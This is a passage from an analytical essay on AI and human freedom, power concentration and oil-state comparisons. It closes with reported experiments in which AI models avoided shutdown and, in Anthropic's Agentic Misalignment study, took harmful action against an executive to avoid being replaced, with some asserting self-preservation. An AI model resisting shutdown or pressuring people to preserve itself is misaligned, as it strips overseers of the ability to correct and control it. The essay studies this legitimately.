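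In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI's text describes something close to a genie with fixed prohibitions, while Anthropic's describes an agent that has some of a sovereign's values but has agreed not to act as a sovereign. Anthropic's approach somewhat resembles Nayebi's ranking, but it relies mostly on the model's overall judgement instead of fixed weights, and reserves absolute rules for a short list of cases.

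One item on that list forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme power over society. A minister who cancelled elections and asked for help staying in power could expect a refusal. But if Anthropic's own leaders made such a request, they could respond to the refusal by retraining the model. The constitution tells Claude to withdraw its help if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct, but not to resist retraining or shutdown even then. Whether the model kept refusing would then depend on whether people inside or outside the company could stop its leaders.

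## Whether people ruled kindly would be free

Suppose the designers succeed in making the computer that runs the country's power and food care about everyone who lives there. Homes are warm, bread costs almost nothing, and fewer people die each winter. People can't overrule the computer, though no one has wanted to for twenty years.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that these people would be slaves. The argument has three premises:

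1. People are free only if nobody can interfere in their choices at will.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in anyone's choices at will.
3. Friendliness might stop it from using this power, but would not take the power away.

It follows that people would be unfree even under a friendly superintelligence. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, concludes that trying to make AI friendly is a distraction, and that anyone who thinks research might lead to a superintelligence should ask whether to do the research at all.

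### Open doors and doorkeepers

The first premise comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who has worked since the 1990s to revive an idea of freedom from the Roman republic. The Romans held that a slave with a kindly master was still unfree, because he could do as he liked only while his master allowed it. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) calls freedom in this sense non-domination, which means not depending on anybody else's will, even a benevolent one.

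Isaiah Berlin defended the main rival view, freedom as non-interference, on which a choice is free if nobody actually blocks or hinders any of the options. This implies that a slave whose master leaves him alone has a good deal of freedom, which some people find deeply counterintuitive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Thomas Hobbes required only that nothing block the option a person prefers.

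To see the difference, suppose a family could stay in its town or move to the coast, and wants to stay.

| What the computer does | Hobbes | Berlin | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes staying impossible | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| It makes moving impossible | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| It allows both, but could prevent either whenever it liked | Free | Free | Unfree |

Berlin objected that on a view like Hobbes's, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. In *The instability of freedom as noninterference*, Pettit makes a parallel argument against Berlin. If every door is open to someone but a powerful doorkeeper could shut any of them, Berlin has to call her free as long as the doorkeeper is kind enough to leave them open, which means she could free herself by flattering him.

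Interference, in Pettit's sense, includes more than force. The computer would also interfere with the family if it fined them for moving, or falsely told them that the coast had no empty houses.

But not all power is domination. Laws interfere with everybody, yet Pettit thinks they are compatible with freedom if citizens share control of them equally. He is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and changing jobs, and thinks people have enough protection in these if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Sparrow points out that nobody could have this relationship with a superintelligence. People would have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs please their owners.

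### Domination by God

A defender of friendly AI might reply that it would interfere only in people's interests, or would ask them what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow answers that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must justify their decisions in terms people accept, and people must be able to stop them if the justification fails. Nobody could stop a friendly superintelligence, even if it patiently explained itself to everyone.

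In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and make them less free. But he denies that people should want to be free, if that means as free as possible. Sparrow needs that premise to conclude that people shouldn't want such a system to exist.

Luck reaches this denial by replacing the computer in Sparrow's argument with God. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him or meet him as an equal. God's perfect goodness doesn't change this, just as the computer's friendliness doesn't change its position over people. So anyone persuaded by Sparrow should also hope that God does not exist. Luck expects people who would welcome God's existence to reject one of the argument's premises instead.

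Some people would accept the consequence. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he did not want there to be a God. The comparison also leaves out how the ruler comes to exist. God is good by definition in Luck's argument, but a company trying to build a good superintelligence might build a bad one. Luck allows for this by discussing only the best case.

Luck's other argument doesn't depend on God. He imagines that humanity, made decadent by what its AI has provided, decides to destroy or subjugate every civilisation that might become a rival. In one future the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity carries out the plan. In another the AI can, and it stops the plan. The second future is better, although the AI in it dominates people. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while leaving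 room for a ruler that would interfere only when it was right to. He compares such a ruler to parents, who on Anca Gheaus's account should keep some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

The example supports less than Luck needs. Any decent state stops people from committing murder, and Pettit has no objection if citizens control the state. Luck's AI has to escape human control only because humanity as a whole wants to commit the crime. That is a reason to have an AI protect outsiders from humanity, but not to let it decide how people who harm nobody should live. Parents also lose authority as their children grow up, while a superintelligence might only get further ahead of the people it rules. Luck does not claim that adults are like children, and he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind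 of ruler.

Sparrow does not seem to have replied in print. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, approaches the same problem from political theory, and the argument counts against Luck's proposal. Rost argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can contest an arbitrary decision only if they can recognise one. If they can't understand a superintelligence's reasons, they can't tell whether it interferes only when it should or whenever it likes. Rost thinks better institutions would not solve this problem and that solving it requires new theory.

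### Three versions of the computer

How far Sparrow's argument applies to the grid-and-food computer depends on what people can do about its decisions. Suppose first that people can overrule the computer by vote, and that the country can act on the result because it has kept its old control rooms staffed and two months of grain in store.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) describes three powers that a state must not hold unchecked, and the computer could have all of them. It could keep people in the country by denying food to anyone who tried to leave, single out a village it disliked, or impose whatever rules it chose on everyone alike. Voting mainly checks the last power. A village that most voters dislike also needs a rule that like cases be treated alike and a court that will hear its complaint.

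Pettit's test is whether people who lose a decision have good reason to think it was just tough luck. If districts take turns going without power, a family whose turn falls on the coldest night has had bad luck. If the same village loses power every time because most voters live elsewhere, its people can reasonably suspect hostility. A computer subject to a vote, a fair rule and a court need not make anyone unfree, however clever it is. Sparrow would doubt that a superintelligence could be kept in this position, because he adopts Bostrom and Yudkowsky's assumption that it could defeat any human check.

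In the second version, the law still lets people overrule the computer, but the control rooms are empty and the warehouses hold three days of food. If a shutdown would kill 10,000 people and the computer adopted a rule that killed 50 people a year in one village, voters who wanted to save lives would have to put up with the rule, and with anything else that did less harm than the shutdown. If they restaffed the control rooms and refilled the warehouses, so that a shutdown would kill only 20, they could save lives by overruling the same decision.

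Domination therefore comes in degrees here, and it is greater when the switch is more difficult or damaging to use. This fits Pettit's view that a ruler dominates more fully when it can interfere with less difficulty or danger. Rost similarly requires that people be able to use an override with the abilities they have.

Pettit adds that an agent doesn't have the power to interfere until it knows it has the means. A forecasting program with no model of politics would therefore not dominate a country, even if the country would starve without it, but the program's owners would once they noticed that they could use it to interfere. A superintelligence would almost certainly know it had the means, so this condition is unlikely to excuse it.

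In the third version, nobody can overrule the computer, but it always does what most people prefer. That instruction does not always tell it what to do. Suppose that in a shortage it can supply hospitals, homes or factories first, and that three equal groups of voters rank them like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Hospitals | Homes | Factories |
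| Group B | Homes | Factories | Hospitals |
| Group C | Factories | Hospitals | Homes |

Two-thirds of voters may prefer hospitals to homes, while two-thirds prefer homes to factories and two-thirds prefer factories to hospitals. Whatever the computer supplies first, two-thirds of voters would rather have had one particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. The computer has to choose by a rule of its own or by setting the order in which it puts the questions. Pettit counts setting the agenda as a way of removing options, so the computer would still have some power to interfere as it liked.

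When the majority is clear, it may dominate the minority. Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book *The Pecking Order* Pettit is answering, objects that if the people as a whole can control the state, they can dominate each individual. Pettit replies that voters are a team with a few ready-made plans, such as elections and lawsuits. Drivers, likewise, can coordinate to avoid collisions but not to attack cyclists, because they have no plan for an attack. But a computer that carries out any majority preference would supply the plan. If most people wanted a village cut off, they would not have to organise, pass a law or find anyone willing to do it.

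A majority might also vote to have an off switch. If the computer installs one, the country begins to return to the first version. If it refuses, it was not following majority preferences. Until people can use the switch, they depend on the computer's continued willingness to do as they ask, like the slave with a kindly master.

### A system that could not want to interfere

Sparrow admits that a superintelligence built so that it could never want to act against people would challenge republican ideas about freedom. At first he says that people would still be at its mercy, since it would succeed if it did want to harm them. He then allows that making the desire impossible would preserve human freedom, though he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also wonders whether a system limited in this way would count as an agent. Luck answers that most people can't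 form a desire to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

Sparrow's second thought fits Pettit's account better. Pettit distinguishes an agent that can interfere if it wants to from the possibility that such an agent will come to exist. Only an existing agent dominates anyone, and it does so however unlikely it is to interfere. The possibility of one is a risk, to be worried about in proportion to its probability. A system that really couldn't want to interfere would seem to pose only the risk that its design was faulty or that someone would alter it.

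But a computer that could not want to interfere at all would be useless for running a grid in a shortage, when it must cut somebody off. Its makers could at most make it unable to want to interfere against people's interests. It might then move a town, ban a food or close a university whenever it judged this good for people, and they could not contest the judgement. Luck quotes Pettit's view that imposing one's own interpretation of other people's interests on them is a clear case of domination. So this computer would dominate people even if it could not wish them harm.

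Whether the computer or the people who set its goals hold the power depends on who can still change those goals. While the ministry can rewrite them whenever it likes, it holds the power and the computer is its instrument. A perfectly obedient computer makes this worse for everybody outside the ministry, because officials no longer need the cooperation of engineers and lorry drivers. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to domination, so this complaint does not depend on a superintelligence existing. Once nobody can change the goals, the power has passed to the computer, even if the goals are exactly those the ministry wrote, because the officials who wrote them can no longer intervene and may even be dead.

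Kolodny thinks the basic wrong is instead being ranked beneath another person, and that it makes little sense to call someone the inferior of an artificial agent. On his view, people could object to the officials behind the computer, but would have no such complaint once no officials were left. Pettit objects that this view requires too little of the powerful. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. If inferiority were the whole problem, Torvald could solve it with complete goodwill, without any change in the law. For Pettit, an agent is anything that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of them, so the grid computer would qualify whether or not it was conscious.

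### Living under a better judge

Even if Sparrow is right that people would lose their freedom, they might gain enough to make up for it. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said that people would want to be the family pet and have someone take care of them all the time. Sparrow doesn't rule out that people should sometimes agree to this, but he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. A superintelligence might well provide such benefits. If it cured most diseases, many people would think the trade worth making for their children's sake.

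Some of the gains would be in freedom. Pettit wants the state to support people who can't support themselves, partly so that nobody can exploit their need. If the computer guaranteed food and heating, a woman who depended on her husband's income could leave him, and a worker could criticise his employer without fear of going hungry. In a 1997 passage that Luck quotes, Pettit remarked that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he described. But people would exchange many small masters for a large one that they couldn't leave, as they could a husband or an employer. Domination varies in several ways at once, and Pettit offers no common measure for weighing the gains against this loss.

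In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, people live in great comfort alongside vastly superior machines called Minds. One reader of the newsletter thezvi complained that these people are pets, since only other Minds can hold a Mind to account. Another replied that people give up control all the time. They do, but an airline passenger who hands control to a pilot also relies on licensing and accident investigators, and can take the train next time.

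A life directed by a better judge might also seem less one's own. Suppose the computer would choose a suitable occupation for nine people in ten, while only six in ten would choose one for themselves. Someone who asks its advice and then decides for herself keeps her freedom and will probably choose better. If the computer assigns occupations, more people will have suitable work, but someone who would make a mediocre painter can't choose to paint anyway. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if it is not the best in itself.

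How much people lose when a system decides for them depends on the decision. Electricity is just as useful whoever routes it, while a friendship or a religious faith is worth much less if somebody else arranged it. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) draws a similar line using the capability approach, which judges how people are doing by what they are really able to do and be. The paper treats a restriction as harmless only if it leaves intact a person's real freedoms and what matters to her idea of a good life. By that test, a computer could harmlessly route her electricity but not choose her occupation.

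Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives more support to rule by the computer. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A farmer who wants to save her cattle can accept a flood warning without understanding how the computer produced it. But Rost notes that people must be able to judge the authority's record. They can see whether the floods came, but not the life someone would have led in the occupation the computer ruled out. Rost also cites David Estlund's point that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to be in charge.

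### Preferences the system has shaped

People's agreement to the computer's rule might not settle whether they are free, because the computer could have shaped their opinions. Suppose 30 per cent of citizens accept its rule in the first year and 90 per cent do twenty years later. If they changed their minds because they watched it end hunger, they were responding sensibly to evidence. But if the computer also selects the news and writes the school lessons, it could have produced the same 90 per cent by leaving out its failures.

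Russell worries that a machine might change what people want to something easier to provide. The danger is greatest in the version that follows majority preferences, because only those preferences guide the computer. It could determine how most people vote and then faithfully carry out the result, so Russell's worry would apply to the whole system of government.

Yet parents, teachers, priests and advertisers all shape what people want, and if shaping always cancelled consent, nobody would ever have consented to anything. Pettit's definition of interference, which includes deception and manipulation but not honest argument, suggests one way to decide which kinds of shaping cancel consent. Another is to ask whether people would keep a preference after learning how they came to have it. A superintelligence could shape the answer to that question too, since people it had raised to be content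 might learn this and still be content. A more reliable test would need people it had not shaped, such as the inhabitants of a region that still ran its own power grid and newspapers.

Citizens who agree in the first year do not have this problem, because they remember life without the computer and could go back to it. But they can't consent for grandchildren who will have no alternative, and Pettit thinks their consent would not make even them free. He holds that a hindrance reduces a person's freedom even if she welcomes it. Someone who agrees to sell himself to a kind master is still a slave, although his agreement might mean that the master has not wronged him, provided he knew what he was selling and could have refused. Each generation could vote again on the computer's rule, but those votes would give little evidence of consent unless somebody had kept the old control rooms working.

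## What happens when rulers stop needing people

Most people in history have lived under rulers they could not vote out. They still had some leverage, because the rulers needed their crops, taxes and military service. Economists and political scientists have studied what happens when rulers need these things less, mostly in countries that depend on oil.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will. People influence these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because none of the systems can run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

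Pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. Firms grow and roast coffee for people because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because some other firm needs their work. A state needs workers to tax, clerks to run its offices and soldiers who will obey. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and widen political rights. Even a dictator needs police, and police who come from the population may refuse to fire on it. Culture has also depended on people, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Machines that could write, spread and act on such a belief would remove that limit.

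If AI systems take over people's work, all these ties weaken without anyone intending it. A firm replaces its staff because its competitors have replaced theirs. A student decides not to train as an accountant because she expects the job to vanish, and the resulting shortage of accountants gives firms another reason to automate. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever while their share of economic power shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

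Repairing one system can weaken another. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody goes hungry. But citizens then depend on the state for their living, and it no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but don't estimate how strong it is. Estimating that would require comparing governments that need their people with governments that need them less.

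### Income from AI and income from oil

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect governments and companies to face the same incentives as rentier states once AI does most of the work. Rentier states live mainly on payments for a resource rather than taxes on their people's work. A dictator who sells oil earns no more when children learn to read, so he has little financial reason to build schools. If AI did most of the work, parents would still want human teachers, but a government that gained no revenue from educated workers would have less reason to pay the teachers.

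*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. The paper treats a shift towards similar dependence on AI companies as the sign that the curse has begun.

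Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken rulers' interest in people more than oil has. Oil will run out, so Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them. An oil state also needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces, jobs that AI and robots might eventually do. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) explores a similar future, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. But he calls it a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be very bad, while Drago and Laine think it will happen by default.

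The comparison is informative only if oil makes rulers less answerable to people, which political scientists have debated for 25 years.

### Whether oil keeps dictators in power

The modern debate began with *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001), which compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. It found that states relying more on oil exports were more authoritarian, even after allowing for other differences between them, and that this was also true outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not. Ross tested several explanations, including that oil money lets a government keep taxes low and hand out favours, and that it pays for repression.

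Comparing countries in this way can be misleading. If a dictator ruins every industry except oil, his country will rely heavily on oil because it is a dictatorship, not the other way round. To avoid such problems, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They asked, for example, whether Venezuela was less democratic when it relied more on oil. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, greater reliance went with less democracy in eight and more democracy in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. Their statistical models of up to 163 countries also did not show that relying on resources made countries less democratic, and some suggested that it made them more so.

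Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Before 1918 no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person a year, in 2007 dollars, and by 1949 only four did. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Haber and Menaldo's data therefore came mostly from years when rulers had little or no oil money.

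Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the other countries' rate was five times as high.

They also objected to comparing oil countries only with their own past. That comparison made oil look harmless, because oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s. But other countries became much more democratic over the same years, so oil may still have held the oil countries back.

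The change around 1980 matters more for AI than the average effect. Oil did not measurably protect dictators when foreign companies took most of the profits. It began to do so after governments gained a large income that did not depend on their people's work, as the theory predicts. But Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove that nationalisation was the cause. Many dictatorships fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and those in oil states may have survived for other reasons.

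The estimated effects are also modest. If the change came in 1980, an increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If it came in 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low because they average over all countries, and other studies find that oil prolongs dictatorships but has no average effect on democracies. If those studies are right, a democracy that grew rich from AI would be in less danger than Drago and Laine suggest.

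In *What have we learned about the resource curse?*, Ross (2014) reviewed the hundreds of studies that had appeared since 2001 and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Others still disagree, including O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, whose *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy and civil rights.

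In Latin America, oil may even have helped democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning argues that this is because rich people fear democracy less when a government can spend oil money instead of taxing them. AI could have the same effect if it made its owners so rich that providing for everyone else cost them almost nothing.

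### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway discovered oil in 1969 and has saved much of the income in a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, doubts that other countries can easily copy this. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service, working courts and a press that monitored both, so the politicians who decided how to use the oil money already had to answer to voters. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

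However, Norway's government has always needed its citizens. About 70 per cent of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and it needs people to staff its hospitals and army. Norway's example suggests that voters can keep control of a windfall while they have other leverage, which is much easier than keeping control without any.

Dictatorships with similar resource incomes can treat people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was 263 per thousand in 1971 and still 109 in 2010. The president's small circle kept the money, and the country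 had hardly any public services apart from its security forces.

Eibl and Hertog think the difference lies in how much each ruler feared a revolt. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar, so he had good reason to win people over. He could sell oil without most of his subjects, but they could still take up arms against him. The rebellion was over by 1976, yet child survival kept improving for more than thirty years. Perhaps Qaboos feared another rebellion, or perhaps he wanted his subjects to live. Drago and Laine assume that powerful actors look after people only for money or to stay in power, but the Omani case does not rule out that some also care about the people they rule.

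Drago and Laine also doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI. Surveillance could expose a plot early, and armed drones could defeat an uprising. A ruler who had bought people off could return to repression once it was safe.

### Votes granted under threat

In the nineteenth century, rich minorities controlled most European governments, yet many of them gave the vote to poorer people who would use it to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that the rich did this because they feared revolution and could not make believable promises to share their wealth in the future.

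Suppose the poor can organise a revolution in only one year out of ten. In that year the government offers them benefits worth 5, but everyone knows the benefits will stop once the crowds go home. Averaged over time, the offer is worth 0.5 a year, so the poor will reject it if a revolution would be worth 2 a year to them. A vote worth 3 a year would satisfy them, because it lets them keep demanding benefits after the danger to the government has passed.

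If the poor could threaten revolution every second year, the same benefits would be worth 2.5 a year on average, and the government could avoid extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany, which had an especially strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy. In Britain, where the threat was less frequent, Earl Grey's government extended the vote in 1832 after serious riots, and Grey said he wanted to prevent a revolution.

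If machines could put down any uprising, the poor could no longer credibly threaten to revolt, and the rich would not need to offer them benefits or votes. People who already had the vote might keep it through law and habit. But governments would lose one reason not to cancel elections, which is the risk that people will fight back.

The theory does not explain every extension of the vote. Women in many countries won the vote without threatening armed revolt. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many members of Britain's elite wanted a wider electorate because it would push politicians to spend on public works instead of favours. Rulers with such reasons might keep sharing power even if nobody could force them to.

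### What a strike costs a ruler

Workers can also pressure a government without using weapons, by refusing to work. Suppose a country's income is 100 a month and its government takes 30 per cent of it in tax. Everyone goes on strike for a concession that would cost the government 10. As a first approximation, assume the country loses exactly the income the strikers would have earned.

| | Labour earns 60% of income | Labour earns 2% of income |
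|---|---|---|
| National income lost each month | 60 | 2 |
| Tax revenue lost each month | 18 | 0.6 |
| Time before the strike has cost the government 10 | 17 days | 17 months |

The strikers would also need money to live on for those 17 months. If most of their income came from the government, the government could end the strike by stopping the payments.

This calculation leaves out bottlenecks, which are jobs that hold up everything else when nobody does them. In a competitive market, workers' pay reflects what a firm would lose if a few of them stopped working, but the loss if all of them stopped can be far greater. A complete general strike today would cost much more than 60 per cent of income, because most machines need somebody to run them. If machines could not mend power lines, human repair crews could bring a country to a halt even if they earned a thousandth of its income. In May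 1974, Protestant workers in Northern Ireland who opposed a new power-sharing government cut the electricity supply, while paramilitaries blocked roads. The government collapsed within two weeks.

A small group of people could keep a lot of leverage in an automated economy, as long as no machine could replace them. But a ruler who understood this would have a reason to automate their jobs first, even if the machines cost more than the workers.

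### Labour's share after full automation

The economist Pascual Restrepo's 2025 paper, *We Won't Be Missed*, examines an economy in which computers could do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which isn't needed for growth. As computing power increases, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Output eventually grows in line with computing power. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

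A simplified example shows why steady wages would not preserve workers' leverage. Suppose people's work adds 1 to national income and computers add two-thirds, so labour earns 60 per cent. Computing power then doubles a little over six times, which raises the computers' contribution to 49, while people's work still adds 1. Labour now earns 2 per cent of an income of 50, and the economy would lose only that share of its output if everyone stopped work. A government that tracked only wages would miss this change because wages have stayed the same.

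Wages could also fall. In a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while some tasks still require people, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Even steady wages would buy less if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy, a danger that Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz raised in 2018.

Workers would keep a larger share of income if people insisted on having human nurses, priests and actors. But this would not necessarily give workers leverage over a ruler, because a strike by actors, for example, would do little harm to a government that got its money from data centres.

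### Ownership, votes and early resistance

People who no longer earned much from work could still own the machines. If a citizens' fund modelled on Norway's owned a third of the computers in the simplified economy, it would receive about sixteen times everyone's combined earnings from work. As owners, citizens might also be able to dismiss a company's managers or refuse to supply a government with computing power. But these rights are useful only if somebody enforces them against the government.

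Owning the old sources of wealth may not be enough to keep power in a fast-growing economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Their disempowerment was relative, though, and many of the landowners remained very comfortable.

People might also act before they lost their leverage. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society drifting towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that they include feedback that speeds up the process but none that slows it down. Jedlička points out that people respond to what they expect. If customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. People who expect advanced AI could similarly cause a sudden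 break in society before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". They might organise against automation or vote to restrict it.

In the strike example, workers could win with 17 days of lost work today what might later take 17 months. They therefore have good reason to act early and turn their leverage into laws and ownership rights that could outlast it. Nineteenth-century crowds did something similar when they accepted the vote.

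Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They answer that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and that a country that restricted AI might fall behind one that did not. These pressures are real, but they don't show that resistance would fail. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed.

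### Machines that strengthen institutions

Well-designed AI systems might also help people keep control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue for each person's interests and keep up with an automated economy. Engineers could give the machines that replace soldiers a soldier's ability to refuse orders. Anthropic's rule that its Claude models must not help anyone seize illegitimate power is an early attempt at something similar.

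Human soldiers impose this check on a government's power whether it likes it or not. Machines would provide it only if someone chose to build it in, and a government that buys its own machines may prefer to leave it out. Aligning each system with its designers' intentions would therefore not solve the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

They also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation in important industries. They regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the more companies and countries will try to get round it. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

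### From oil states to a superintelligence

Oil has no goals, so people decided what to do with the money in every country in these studies. Their choices depended on their own motives and on what others could force them to do. If AI simply became a new source of income for human governments, the record of oil states would be a reasonable guide. It would suggest that most established democracies would survive and many dictatorships would last longer, with very large differences among dictators.

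Equatorial Guinea's example is a poorer guide to how a superintelligence would act if it had replaced the government. In the inequality n + w > c, oil money reduces n, the ruler's need for people. The example provides no evidence about w, the weight a machine would give to people for their own sake, because a machine would not get its concern for others from a human upbringing. Its designers might give it more concern for ordinary people than Equatorial Guinea's president has shown, or they might fail to give it any.

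The oil studies also include no ruler who could do without people altogether. Teodoro Obiang, the president of Equatorial Guinea, needs his security forces, and he knows they could overthrow him, since he took power in a military coup in 1979. The data from oil states therefore can't show whether rulers would treat people steadily worse as they need them less, or whether most of the harm would come only when machines replace the last human guards.

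## Experiments on deference and on allocating resources

Oil states show what human rulers do when they need people less. Researchers can't observe a superintelligence in that position, but they can order an existing AI model to stop, or give it money to share out, and record what it does. Most of these experiments date from 2025 or 2026, and companies have already replaced many of the models tested.

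### Orders to stop

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, asked thirteen leading models to work through a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered further problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

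Telling the models to comply with a shutdown cut the rate at which they resisted it to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate only to 67 per cent. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered the rate to 2 per cent.

The models might have been trying to survive or to finish the maths. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. With colleagues at Google DeepMind, they rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

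| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has finished its task | 100% |

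The 7 per cent is not comparable with Palisade's figures, because the DeepMind team counted anything but immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each version that used the clearer instructions.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were unsure which of two instructions took priority. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. In a third of its failures without advance instruction, that reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Palisade's researchers largely agree that the models were trying to complete the task, and say they never claimed to have found a survival instinct.

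A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that Russell's coffee-fetching robot has no survival instinct either, and that a model that avoids being switched off because it has maths problems to solve is doing much the same thing. The commenter added that developers can't write an instruction in advance for every harmful shortcut a model might find. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the problem is manageable because an instruction can override a goal that somebody typed in. He would worry much more about a goal that persisted across tasks and that no instruction could override.

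Both points seem right. The experiment shows that a current model can reason its way to avoiding shutdown in order to carry out an ordinary task, and that one clear sentence can prevent this if someone has foreseen the situation. Even after 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

In a second set of results from 2025, reported in *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers at Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's emails showing that an executive was about to shut the model down or replace it. Many models took harmful action against the executive to prevent this. Most still did so when the researchers had given them no goal and the emails said that the replacement would pursue the same aims, so unfinished work does not explain the results. Some models wrote that they distrusted this assurance, and others asserted that self-preservation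 mattered. Anthropic suspected that a mixture of a wish to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up caused the behaviour.

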